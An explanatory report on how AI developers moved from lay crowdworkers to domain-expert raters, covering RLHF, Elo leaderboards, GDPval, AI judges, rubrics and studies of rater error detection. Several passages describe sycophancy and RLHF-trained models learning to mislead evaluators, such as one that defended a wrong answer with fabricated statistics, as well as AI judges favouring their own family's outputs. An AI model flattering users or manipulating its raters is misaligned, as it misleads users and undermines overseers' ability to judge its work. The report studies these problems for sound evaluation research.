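# Moving from Lay Crowdworkers to Expert Raters in Frontier AI Evaluation

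## What do human raters measure, and who counts as an expert?

Companies that build large language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, depend on human raters to judge the models' answers. Developers use these judgements to train models and evaluate them. For years, most of this work went to lay raters, also called crowdworkers, who have no special training in the subject. Companies and researchers usually hire them through online platforms. As models took on harder tasks, developers also began to pay expert raters, such as doctors, lawyers and scientists, chosen for their training or professional experience in the subject of the answer. This change affects what the ratings mean, because the two groups may miss different mistakes.

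A patient on HealthTap, a website where physicians answer medical questions, asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix their subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no. The air usually comes from a collapsed lung and is drained with a tube. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, put the same question to a language model, which replied that surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. Suppose a model had instead answered, "Yes. The surgery removes the damaged tissue that lets the air escape, so it usually resolves the problem." A lay rater sees a direct answer with a plausible mechanism, may remember that surgeons operate on people with emphysema, and marks it correct. A chest physician marks it wrong because that surgery treats a chronic disease of the lung's air sacs that happens to share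 the name.

In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten domain experts examined answers from scholarly question-answering systems. Five of them were concerned about false statements that sound plausible and would mislead non-experts.

### How ratings turn into training and test scores

In training, raters usually compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers use many of these picks to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how well raters would like any given answer. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one widely used method, which gives each answer a number *r* and puts the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If the bold surgery answer scores 2 and the doctor's dry "no" scores 1, the predicted chance that a rater prefers the surgery answer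 is 73%. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then adjusts the language model until its answers earn high scores from the reward model. Nobody has to check the medicine at any stage, so if enough raters liked the surgery answer, training pushes the model towards more answers like it.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three easily confused things: whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time approves it, and what the reward model predicts. Developers want correct answers, but training optimizes for the reward model's prediction. Establishing correctness typically takes several experts with no time limit, which is too expensive at the scale training requires.

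Evaluators can use the same comparisons to rank models. Many leaderboards use the Elo system from chess, which raises a model's rating when raters prefer its answers and lowers it when they do not. *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) gives the expected score of model A against model B as 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)), where R_A and R_B are the models' ratings. A lead of 100 points therefore corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons if there are no ties. Other evaluations ask raters to score an answer from 1 to 5, judge whether it is correct, or note whether it contains a particular behaviour.

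Raters can prefer different answers without any of them being mistaken, so their preferences don't measure correctness alone. In two datasets where several people had judged every pair of answers, Zhang and colleagues found that raters took opposing sides on 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. When they sorted samples of these disagreements by cause, more than three quarters involved matters such as length, complexity or an ambiguous request, while factual errors and similar defects played a part in 14% of the cases from one dataset and 24% from the other. Subject expertise gives a rater no special authority on questions of style, such as whether an answer should use bullet points.

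### Flattery, manipulation and wrong answers that pass

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, praise or validate a user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. Suppose 100 patients ask about a surgery in neutral words, and the model wrongly recommends it to 10 of them. Another 100 patients ask the same question but add that they feel sure the surgery will work, and the model wrongly recommends it to 35. The medical facts are the same in both groups, so the extra 25 percentage points measure sycophancy.

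Evaluator manipulation is model behaviour that wins a rater's approval by influencing the rater's judgement instead of by being right or useful. It can arise without anyone intending it. Wen and colleagues found that ordinary RLHF, with no instruction to deceive, made wrong answers more convincing. One trained model defended a wrong answer about academic publishing with fabricated statistics, and the rater commented that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

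Suppose an old and a new version of a model each get 50 of 100 questions right, but raters approve 55 of the old version's answers and 70 of the new one's. This suggests manipulation but doesn't prove it, because the new version may explain its right answers better. To find out, an evaluator has to look separately at how often raters approve wrong answers.

Susceptibility is the share of wrong or misleading answers that a rater approves. An answer can mislead without containing a false sentence. For example, a reply might accurately describe how well a surgery works for a chronic lung disease but leave the patient to draw the wrong conclusion. A rater who approves 5 of 20 such replies has a susceptibility of 25% on them.

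Studies of answer correctness use a narrower figure, the false positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that raters accept as correct. Suppose a batch of 100 medical answers contains 40 wrong ones. A lay rater who accepts 20 of the 40 has a false positive rate of 50%, and a physician who accepts 8 has a rate of 20%. The 60 right answers don't affect either rate. Many evaluations instead report an overall error rate, which can make a rater look safer. If the same lay rater also rejects 6 of the right answers, their overall error rate is only 26%, although they accept half of the wrong answers.

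### The rater as target and the rater as detector

All of these measurements use people, but they use them in two different roles.

When raters are the targets, a study measures how often people are misled. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 members of the public 15 short medical conversations with a chatbot, five of which contained inaccurate advice. Depending on the conversation, between 11% and 36% of participants agreed that the inaccurate advice was accurate. The two researchers labelled the advice themselves, without a clinician's review, so the figures depend on whether their labels were correct. A more discerning rater pool, meaning the group of people from whom an evaluation draws its judges, tends to lower such figures. If the chest physician replaced the lay rater, the same surgery answer would no longer count as a successful deception.

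When raters act as detectors, the result is how often they label an answer as flattering or misleading. That rate depends on their sensitivity, which is the share of real cases they detect, and their specificity, which is the share of non-cases they correctly leave unmarked.

In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) asked lay raters and two clinically trained raters to mark where a chatbot, replying to someone in distress, endorsed that person's account of events or of who was to blame. The trained raters agreed on 30 instances of endorsement. By majority vote, the lay raters caught 18 of them, a sensitivity of 60%. Their specificity was 86%, meaning they marked endorsement in 14% of the instances where both trained raters saw none. The sensitivity estimate is imprecise because it rests on only 30 cases (95% interval 42% to 75%). Endorsement is also not always sycophancy,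 since someone whom others have treated badly may deserve agreement.

The same rating error has opposite names in the two roles. In a correctness study, "positive" means "judged correct", so a lay rater who accepts the surgery answer produces a false positive. If the study had instead asked raters to flag misleading answers, the same error would be a false negative and would lower sensitivity.

Sensitivity and specificity require someone to say what the real cases are. Usually that someone is another group of people, so it matters how far they agree with each other. The common measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

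κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two raters each approve 80 of 100 answers and give the same verdict on 84. By chance they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For graded scales, researchers often use a weighted version that penalises small disagreements less than large ones.

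In the study by Chi and colleagues, weighted kappa between the two trained raters was 0.80 for soothing language but only 0.40 for endorsement, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.64. The experts therefore agreed least on the behaviour closest to sycophancy. The 60% figure avoids this problem by counting only the endorsements that both raters marked, but this excludes the contested cases. Shekar and colleagues had four physicians answer yes, maybe or no on whether each model answer was accurate. To handle disagreement, they counted an answer as highly accurate only if nobody said no and at most two said maybe. Both solutions are reasonable, but neither makes the reference infallible. A high kappa would not do so either, because two raters fooled by the surgery answer would still agree with each other.

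### What "expert" has meant

There is no standard qualification for an expert rater, and an expert in one study could easily be a lay rater in another. Wu and Aji's 20 experts each held at least a master's degree, in any subject, from an English-speaking country. That is defensible for comparing answers to general-knowledge questions, but a master's degree in history doesn't qualify someone to judge medical answers. Wen and colleagues described their raters as expert human subjects. Most of those who judged reading questions said they were teachers, writers, editors or college students, and those who judged computer programs were ten computer science or electronic engineering students with Python experience. In *Beyond Facts* (2025), the "expert annotations" came from five paid students, who looked things up online and settled their verdicts by majority vote because none of them could be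 proficient in every subject. Chi and colleagues recruited their two experts from a university's professional counselling programme.

Other projects have much stricter requirements. *LMR-BENCH* (2025), a test of whether AI systems can reproduce published research on language models, required each annotator to meet at least two of three conditions: a doctorate or several peer-reviewed publications, at least two recent first-authored papers at leading venues, and experience reviewing for such venues or a comparable research standing. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025) used "expert" only for a specialist in clinical pharmacology with 23 years of practice. They called a hospital doctor with four years' experience "advanced" and one with a single year a "beginner". A German specialist with 23 years of practice could still fail Wu and Aji's test for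 lack of a degree from an English-speaking country.

Judgements did not always change steadily with experience. Krichevsky and colleagues had all three doctors compare the language of answers by physicians and by ChatGPT. The beginner and the expert both rated the physicians' language higher, while the advanced evaluator showed no significant preference. With only one doctor at each level, this pattern could reflect individual temperament as much as experience.

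The word "expert" covers several things at once. Subject knowledge lets the chest physician see that the surgery treats a different disease. Training in the rating task teaches a rater how to use the scale and how to judge an answer that is wrong but beautifully written. A physician can lack that training, while Wu and Aji's crowdworkers had each completed more than 5,000 online assignments but weren't required to know any subject. Wen and colleagues gave their raters warm-up examples and checked their error rates. They also gave raters a financial motive to be accurate, paying $3 for a correct verdict on a reading question and $1.50 for an incorrect one. A bored specialist may miss an error that a lay rater with money at stake would catch by looking it up. So when experts do better than a crowd, knowledge is only one possible reason.

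### Separating the people from the task

An evaluation's result can change with either the rater pool or the protocol. The protocol is everything about the judging task except who judges, including the instructions, scale, time limit, tools and pay. A lay rater with ten minutes and a search engine may well reject the surgery answer, while a physician with fifteen seconds at the end of a night shift may accept it. Wen and colleagues allowed three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program, and their raters could run the programs on their own test cases. The false positive rates they found depend on those conditions as well as on the raters.

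To isolate the effect of expertise, researchers need to change the raters but keep the protocol the same. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) nearly does this. Three communication specialists judged conversations using the same criteria, scale and questions as crowdworkers. But the specialists also co-wrote the paper, so they probably differed from the crowd in motivation as well as training. They disagreed with each other often enough that the paper warns against treating expert ratings as ground truth. Wu and Aji also gave both their groups the same instructions, though the experts cost more to employ. Agreement between the groups was barely above chance, with a kappa of 0.08 on the 200 comparisons that the experts judged.

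Chi and colleagues changed both the raters and the scoring guide, giving lay raters a version they had adapted for people without clinical training. The guide's wording may therefore explain some of the endorsement that those raters missed, but it is impossible to tell from the study how much.

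## How and why did AI companies turn to domain experts?

When AI companies turned to experts, they also changed the work they gave raters. The clearest dated example is xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, which employs its own raters and calls them "AI tutors". Rivals typically rely on contractors from outside firms, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026), so changes in their rater pools are harder to see. These firms include Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI.

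On 12 September 2025, xAI laid off at least 500 people from the team that labels data for Grok, according to Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok*. The Decoder reported that the cuts targeted generalists and removed about a third of the team, just after staff took skills tests to determine their future roles. At the same time, xAI announced that it would "immediately surge" its specialist team tenfold, in fields such as science, medicine and finance.

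From the start of 2026, xAI sought specialists, including accountants, scientists and even comedians. One job advertisement, described in Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk Is Poaching Wall Street Talent for Grok*, asked for at least a master's degree in a finance-related field and offered up to $100 an hour. But xAI laid off more tutors in March, and by early June it had paused specialist hiring. Perfil's *xAI frena la contratación de especialistas para entrenar a Grok* cites insiders who called the pause temporary and blamed it partly on an overloaded human resources department. Within a week, *xAI recruits Chinese AI tutors in push into China* (Liang, 2026) reported new recruitment, so the freeze was either short or partial.

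xAI has published no headcount that would settle whether the tenfold plan held. If 500 people were a third of the team, about 1,000 remained after the cuts. In June 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) described a team that included "hundreds of experts". Tenfold growth to a number in the hundreds is possible only if xAI started with fewer than 100 specialists. It seems safer to conclude that xAI changed the mix of its raters than that it built the expert workforce it had promised.

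### Why lay raters were no longer enough

Perfil reported that xAI recruited bankers and private lenders to make Grok better at financial strategy and more attractive to Wall Street firms. Apart from such commercial motives, any developer with a strong model needs raters who can tell a good answer from a bad one, because otherwise their ratings are uninformative.

GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions designed to resist a web search. Experts with PhDs answer 65% of them correctly, while skilled non-experts manage 34% even with web access, according to Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, a results page from a company that ranks AI models. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) lists a score of 94.6% on the 198 hardest questions for GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's flagship model that July. When a non-expert disagrees with such a model about one of these questions, the non-expert is usually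 wrong. Non-expert raters who trust their own knowledge will therefore reject many right answers, and those who go by what sounds plausible will accept many of the wrong ones.

These scores also raise doubts about experts as raters, since experts score far below the model too. The problem is partly offset because checking a solution is often easier than producing one. A physicist may spot a false step in a derivation that they could not have written. The people in GPQA answered questions and did not judge anyone else's answers, so their scores are only indirect evidence about raters.

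### GDPval: professionals judging professional work

Experts now write difficult tasks and the criteria for scoring them, and compare the results. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used professionals at nearly every step. It is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing models, and its tasks come from paid office work instead of exams. The researchers took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and, within each, chose the mainly digital occupations that account for the most wages. Professionals wrote 1,320 tasks for the resulting 44 occupations.

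The task writers had at least four years' experience in their occupation, and 14 on average. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz, and OpenAI accepted fewer than one in ten applicants. Each writer supplied a request, usually with reference files, and a finished piece of work that met it. Every task then went through at least three human reviews. A professional takes about seven hours on average to complete a task.

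One task is to draw a one-page stage plan for a touring band, with the front of the stage at the bottom of the page and the bassist's amplifier at stage right. Stage right is the performers' right as they face the audience, so the amplifier belongs on the left side of the page. If a model drew an attractive plan with the two sides swapped, a lay rater who took "stage right" to mean the right side of the page would miss the error, but a sound technician would see that the crew would set up the band on the wrong sides of the stage.

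For 220 of the tasks, OpenAI hired more professionals from the relevant occupation as graders. They saw the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, ranked the work and explained their rankings in writing. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) adds that the graders used detailed rubrics. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Each model attempted each task three times, and three graders compared each attempt with the human professional's work. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, or about a year of full-time work for one person.

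The best model in the original test, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human professional in 47.6% of cases. This result depends on the model's ability and on what the graders valued.

### How far the experts agreed, and what they preferred

Patwardhan and colleagues recorded each verdict as 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if they preferred the human's and 0.5 for a tie. They then measured the agreement between two verdicts, H₁ and H₂, as:

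agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

If one grader prefers the model and another calls a tie, that counts as 50% agreement. By this measure, agreement between experts averaged 71% across the tasks. Two graders who tossed coins and never called a tie would average 50%, so the experts shared a fairly loose standard.

OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time, almost as often as another expert would. This average doesn't show whether the disagreements were random or consistently favoured some models. If experts disagree randomly, hiring more of them cancels out much of the error, but an AI grader that favours one company's models will keep favouring them however often it runs. The grader agreed less with experts about work from OpenAI's stronger models, which the researchers connected to earlier evidence that models often favour their own responses.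 They recommended human experts as the main method.

Agreement was highest for weak models, because graders could easily tell their work from a professional's. Expert verdicts are therefore likely to become less consistent as models become good enough that only experts can judge them. When OpenAI asked other experts to re-rate tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they judged the model's work better than the human's in about 23% of ratings and bad or catastrophic in about 29%. Their most common verdict was that the work was usable but weaker than the human's.

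The graders' written explanations suggest some reasons for their choices. When Claude, Gemini and Grok lost, it was most often because they had not fully followed the instructions. GPT-5 had the fewest such failures and lost mainly on formatting. It did particularly well on accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.1, which came first overall, stood out for document formatting and slide layout.

A later experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers gave GPT-5 a longer prompt with instructions to check its work, mainly by converting its documents to images and inspecting them. This eliminated the black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs, and experts' preference for GPT-5's work rose by five percentage points. Formatting may not explain the whole gain, since the researchers also instructed GPT-5 to check for correctness. Formatting also matters in professional work, because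 nobody can present a slide with half its text cut off. But experts' preferences reflect both substance and presentation, and a win rate alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

The comparisons were not perfectly blind, either. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. A grader who preferred one model could have guessed which work came from it.

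### AI judges take over the grading

OpenAI continued to publish win rates on GDPval for a while. *Introducing GPT‑5.5* reports that the model wins or ties 84.9% of the time. But when the company launched GPT-5.6 in July 2026, its results table had scores from GDPval-AA instead of a GDPval win rate. GDPval-AA is a version of the benchmark in which Artificial Analysis uses language models as judges to compare other models' work.

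Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the current version, 2.1, in which models attempt the same 220 tasks, with up to 250 turns per task. For each comparison, one of three AI judges (GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Claude Opus 5) receives the task, the reference files and two anonymous submissions, and picks the better submission. Artificial Analysis converts the verdicts into Elo ratings, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fixed at 1600. In late 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866, ahead of Muse Wonder Full on 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on 1856. Each rating has a margin of about 26 points either way, so the order of the top three could easily be different.

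Human professionals wrote the tasks, but AI models from three companies now judge the answers. Using three companies' models reduces the effect of any one model's bias toward its own family, but it doesn't correct for weaknesses that all three might share, such as overrating polished documents.

The previous version, GDPval-AA v2, allows a rough comparison between the two kinds of grading. Artificial Analysis introduced it on 15 June 2026, replacing a single AI judge with three and setting human professionals' work at about 1,000 Elo, according to a secondary source, systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. In OpenAI's July table, GPT-5.5 scores 1,494 on that version and Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 962. By the usual Elo formula, GPT-5.5 should beat a professional about 94% of the time and Gemini about 45%. The corresponding GDPval figures in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 announcement are 84.9% and 67.3%.

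| Model | GDPval, wins or ties against a professional | GDPval-AA v2, win rate implied by Elo |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | about 94% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% | about 45% |

Both measures rank GPT-5.5 first, but the gap between the models is about 18 points on one and 49 on the other. Ties explain some of this difference, since OpenAI's figure counts a tie as a success and Elo counts it as half a win. The models may also have had different tools and settings. It is impossible to say how much of the remaining difference comes from the judges, but joining the two series into a single line on a graph would be misleading.

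### Rubrics separate writing the standard from applying it

A rubric is a list of criteria for marking an answer. For the question about lung reduction surgery, a chest physician might require three points: the surgery does not treat air trapped under the skin, the air usually comes from a collapsed lung, and doctors drain it with a tube. A lay rater or an AI judge could then check each point without much medical expertise. The physician writes the rubric once, and evaluators can reuse it for every later model.

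HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark, applies this idea to 5,000 health conversations. Physicians wrote the rubrics, and in the version that Artificial Analysis runs, GPT-4.1 grades the responses against them. The legal AI company Harvey has a similar benchmark of 120 private legal tasks, each with between 44 and 90 criteria. Artificial Analysis has three AI judges mark every criterion.

With rubrics that long, the scoring rule can greatly change a model's score. Suppose a model has an independent 98% chance of meeting each of 55 criteria, the median number in Harvey's benchmark. If the score is the share of criteria met, the model averages 98%. If a task counts only when the model meets every criterion, the average falls to 0.98^55, or about 33%. Artificial Analysis switched its headline figure for the legal benchmark from the first kind of score to a stricter version of the second, and it warns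 that results before and after the change are not comparable.

A rubric can also miss whatever its writer did not anticipate. An answer could meet all three of the chest physician's criteria, then recommend a dangerous home remedy and still get full marks. At Harvey, when human experts compared two otherwise comprehensive answers, invented facts in one were a main reason for preferring the other. Artificial Analysis and Harvey therefore added a separate check. One AI judge lists possible false statements, a second tries to dismiss them, and any serious one it cannot dismiss reduces the task's score to zero. The check covers claims that contradict the case documents or have no basis in them. It does not test whether the answer gets the law right, so a memo that misstates a statute can still pass.

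Flattery can go unnoticed in the same way. If no criterion mentions it, a flattering answer and a plain one with the same content should get the same mark. This is an advantage over asking raters which answer they prefer, because flattery can't raise the score, but the evaluator never learns that the answer was flattering.

### What else changed with the raters

Older crowd ratings and newer expert ratings differ in time and pay as well as expertise. Wen and colleagues' raters had three minutes for a reading question and could earn $3, while GDPval's graders took 109 minutes on average the first time they judged a task. OpenAI valued that time at $86, using median wages for each occupation, and acknowledged that this probably understates what such experienced people cost. At the top rate in xAI's finance advertisement, 109 minutes would cost about $182.

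GDPval didn't include lay raters who judged the same work with the same time and reference files and who also had to explain each choice, so its results don't show how much the graders' professional experience contributed. Harder tasks can also hide experts' advantage, because an expert may miss more errors in work that takes seven hours than a lay rater misses in the answer to a simple question.

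Raters now have AI tools of their own. Some uses are open and limited. For example, OpenAI's models screened the tasks that professionals submitted to GDPval and flagged possible errors, but the professionals kept the final say and were told to treat the feedback as suggestions. Secret use is a bigger problem for an evaluation. Mercor says it has caught some of its contractors using AI.

Suppose physicians accept 20% of wrong answers and a chatbot accepts 50%. If 30% of the physicians secretly let the chatbot decide, the evaluator will measure a false positive rate of 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 50% = 29% and attribute it to physicians. If the chatbot instead accepted fewer wrong answers than the physicians do, they would look better at catching wrong answers than they are. The evaluator might not notice either problem by checking agreement, because raters who consult the same chatbot will tend to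 agree with each other.

### Where lay judgement remains

Even GDPval used generalists for some of the work. They checked that each task met the project's requirements before someone from the occupation reviewed its content.

Lay people have much more influence on Arena, a public website where visitors ask a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Voters need no qualification in the subject they ask about. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists each company's best rating in March 2026, with Anthropic on 1,503, xAI on 1,495, Google on 1,494 and OpenAI on 1,481. Anthropic's 22-point lead over OpenAI corresponds to winning about 53% of votes between their models, so modest differences in tone or layout could change the order.

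Chatbot companies also collect ratings from their own users, often through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In A/B tests, they give randomly chosen groups of users different versions of a model and compare how the groups respond. These tests cost little per judgement. They can also measure things that experts are poorly placed to judge, such as whether a worried patient would understand a physician-approved explanation. But users may also reward a model for agreeing with them, as they apparently did when a sycophantic version of GPT-4o performed well in OpenAI's A/B tests in 2025.

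## Do experts catch confident errors that lay raters miss?

When lay and expert raters judge the same answers, the experts usually catch more errors, though they still miss many. Few studies make this comparison directly, and those that do often leave it unclear whether the experts caught more because they knew more or because they read more carefully.

### An early test with planted errors

In their 2023 experiment, Wu and Aji chose 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress, and used GPT-4 to write 12 answers to each, six of about 100 words and six of about 50. Some answers were correct, some contained minor or major factual errors, and some were factually correct but had spelling or grammatical mistakes. The researchers checked the answers by hand and edited those that lacked the intended flaws. Then 377 crowdworkers judged all 5,280 pairings, and 20 "experts" with master's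 degrees judged a sample of 200.

The table gives some of the resulting Elo ratings.

| Kind of answer | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, short | 970 | 1029 |
| One minor factual error, long | 1074 | 1137 |
| Several major factual errors, long | 1025 | 892 |
| Correct facts but poor grammar, long | 1015 | 1108 |

The crowdworkers rated long answers with several major errors above short correct ones, and the experts did the reverse. By the Elo formula, a crowdworker would pick the flawed answer about 58% of the time, while an expert would pick the correct one about 69% of the time. Length accounts for some of this, since both groups tended to favour longer answers. When both answers are long, crowdworkers would pick the correct one 59% of the time and experts 83%, so factual errors lowered the crowd's ratings, but only slightly. Crowdworkers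 also rated well-written answers with major errors about the same as true answers in poor grammar, whereas experts rated the true answers 216 points higher.

The experts' advantage may have come from taking more care rather than from their education. They spent about two minutes on each comparison, while the crowdworkers could submit a verdict after 20 seconds. One of the answers with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga, and a rater wouldn't need a master's degree to doubt that advice. The experts' degrees could also be in any subject, and Wu and Aji had removed questions on programming and mathematics so that differences in ability would matter less.

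The experts' ratings are also less precise than they look. There are 66 ways to pair 12 kinds of answer, so 200 comparisons average only about three per pair. The ratings of 1029 and 892 therefore mostly reflect how those two kinds of answer did against the other ten. The low agreement between the two groups doesn't by itself show who was right, but the researchers knew which answers contained errors, and the experts did better by that measure.

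Even the experts lowered a long answer's rating by only 25 points for a single minor error, which means they would prefer the fully correct version just 54% of the time. Some minor errors were invented names, such as a meditation professional called John Zen, and a rater might notice one without thinking that it spoils the answer. Wu and Aji therefore also asked raters to judge accuracy separately. Even then, the crowd rated short answers with major errors almost the same as short correct ones (955 and 963), while the experts rated the ones with errors far lower (787 and 1040).

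### Health graduates and laypeople on the same answers

*MedHalu* (Agarwal, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested raters who did have relevant training. The study recruited 30 people with a degree in health or medicine and 30 without, all native English speakers in the UK, through the same online platform. Both groups judged the same 500 answers to health questions. Three people from each group judged each answer, and each rater had two hours for a batch of 50. In the full dataset, about three quarters of the answers contained errors that the researchers had instructed GPT-3.5 to plant. One answer repeated a familiar folk belief, claiming that exposure to cold is the main cause of pneumonia and that dairy products contribute by building up mucus.

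The experts, who were health graduates, scored 0.70 on macro-F1, and the laypeople scored 0.57. Macro-F1 penalises both missed errors and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The average of sensitivity and specificity is easier to interpret, because a coin toss gets 50%. On that measure, the health graduates averaged 84% and the laypeople 75% on short questions that medical experts had written. On questions about medication, the figures were 73% and 61%. But on longer questions that members of the public had sent to the US National Library of Medicine, the gap nearly disappeared, with the health graduates at 58%, only slightly better than a coin toss, and the laypeople at 54%.

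The exact size of the gap is uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues also report a kappa of 0.83 between the experts and the planted labels. Kappa can't exceed raw agreement, so the experts should have been right at least 83% of the time, yet their accuracy on the three sets of questions ranged from 59% to 81%. The same experts appear to have validated the dataset, which may have favoured them. They said they had checked answers on health websites and in UpToDate, a reference work for clinicians, so part of their advantage may come from knowing where to look.

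Shekar and colleagues found that laypeople called AI answers valid 95% of the time when physicians had rated them highly accurate, and 87% of the time when physicians had given them a low rating. The low-rated group included answers that most of the physicians had marked "maybe" instead of "no", so the 87% is not a false positive rate. The comparison also couldn't reveal the physicians' own mistakes, because their ratings were the standard.

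A follow-up experiment suggests that physicians have biases of their own. Three physicians who could see which answers came from AI rated them less accurate than doctors' answers, while six others who couldn't see this found no significant difference. Raters who distrust everything an AI writes will catch more of its errors but also reject more of its right answers, so a fair comparison has to count both.

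Lay raters raise false alarms too. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), crowdworkers who had passed a qualification task marked errors in texts that computer programs had written from data. The researchers, who knew the task well, reviewed 108 of these marks and judged only 45.3% correct.

### Why subject knowledge should help

Raters who can't check an answer's claims have to judge it by how fluent, long and confident it is, and a false answer can be all three. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) draws on earlier research to argue that false medical statements are hard to spot because they use the right terms and seem logically coherent.

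In an example from *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, a 2026 study of scholarly answers, an expert asked what a diffractive optic is. According to the answer, it modifies light through processes such as reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion. All four are real processes, and the answer reads like a textbook. But diffractive optics work by diffraction, as the expert pointed out and as their name suggests. Half of the experts in the study feared that plausible falsehoods of this kind would mislead other readers.

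People without expertise can catch some errors. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examined AI feedback on statistics exams. A student faulted for writing "0.30€" instead of "30 cents" will probably realise that the two are the same. But several pieces of feedback confused ordinal variables, whose categories have a natural order, with nominal ones, whose categories don't. A student still learning the difference could easily believe such a confident explanation, although the researchers did not test this.

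Knowledge also helps people see which details matter. In *LexPilot* (2026), eight law students and eight students without legal training looked at a civil case for two minutes, then described it from memory to a legal assistant. Their descriptions were similar in length, but the law students covered 86.6% of the details that experts considered essential, compared with 68.1% for the others. The participants didn't judge AI answers, but a rater who overlooks an essential fact is unlikely to notice when an answer gets it wrong.

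A simple model makes the expected advantage explicit. Let *k* be the share of wrong answers in which a rater recognises the error, and let *a* be the share of the remaining wrong answers that the rater accepts because they seem convincing. Then:

false positive rate = (1 − k) × a

Suppose a lay rater recognises the error in 20% of wrong answers about lungs and accepts 80% of the rest. Their false positive rate is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. A chest physician who recognises 70% of the errors and also accepts 80% of the rest has a rate of 0.3 × 0.8 = 24%. If the same physician judges answers about tax law, they might recognise only 20% of the errors, and their rate would return to 64%. In this model, experts still rely on the quality of the writing when they don't recognise an error, but this happens less often within their own subject.

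Some evidence suggests that specialists can judge whether an answer is right separately from how well it reads. In *AI-assisted decision-making in mild traumatic brain injury*, four emergency physicians rated ChatGPT's answers on 17 cases. They scored answers with critical errors about two points lower for scientific soundness but only slightly lower for ease of understanding, and the tiny second difference was not statistically significant. Only five answers had critical errors. No laypeople rated the answers, so the study can't show that lay raters would have confused clarity with correctness.

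Evidence suggests that a convincing argument persuades laypeople almost regardless of its truth. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered questions on subjects such as physics and probability, discussed some of them with an AI model instructed to argue for a particular answer, and could then change their answers. When participants never learned whether they had been right, a model that had consistently argued for wrong answers persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for a model that had consistently argued for right answers. True claims were more persuasive than false ones only when participants were already very confident in their own answer. This fits the idea that people need some independent basis for judging a claim, although people can feel confident without having one.

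The evidence that lay readers favor longer answers seems stronger than the evidence that they favor confident ones. A review of medical studies, *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, found that patients often appreciated the extra detail in longer AI answers, even though clinicians found occasional inaccuracies in them. When Denecke and Gabarron showed members of the public confident and tentative medical advice, the wording made little difference to their trust, partly because participants tended to regard the chatbot as confident either way. Accuracy mattered much more, with trust about two points lower on a seven-point scale when the advice was inaccurate. Tone, accuracy and medical topic varied together across only 15 conversations, so the effect of tone alone remains uncertain. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that lay raters simply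 reward confident-sounding answers.

### Does the advantage end with the speciality?

The study by Krichevsky and colleagues allows a small comparison, because its three doctors all judged the same 70 ChatGPT answers to questions about medicines. Most of the questions came from hospital physicians. The specialist in clinical pharmacology reported false information in 55.7% of the answers. The internal medicine doctor with four years' experience reported it in 32.9%, and the doctor with one year's experience in 45.7%.

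The specialist, judging answers in their own field, flagged the most. Of the other two doctors, the less experienced one flagged more answers, so general experience doesn't explain the difference between them. That doctor also worked in clinical toxicology, which overlaps with pharmacology, so closeness to the subject might have mattered more than years of practice. But the doctor who flagged the fewest answers may have just been more lenient. The percentages also reflect each doctor's own verdicts, so a higher figure could include more false alarms.

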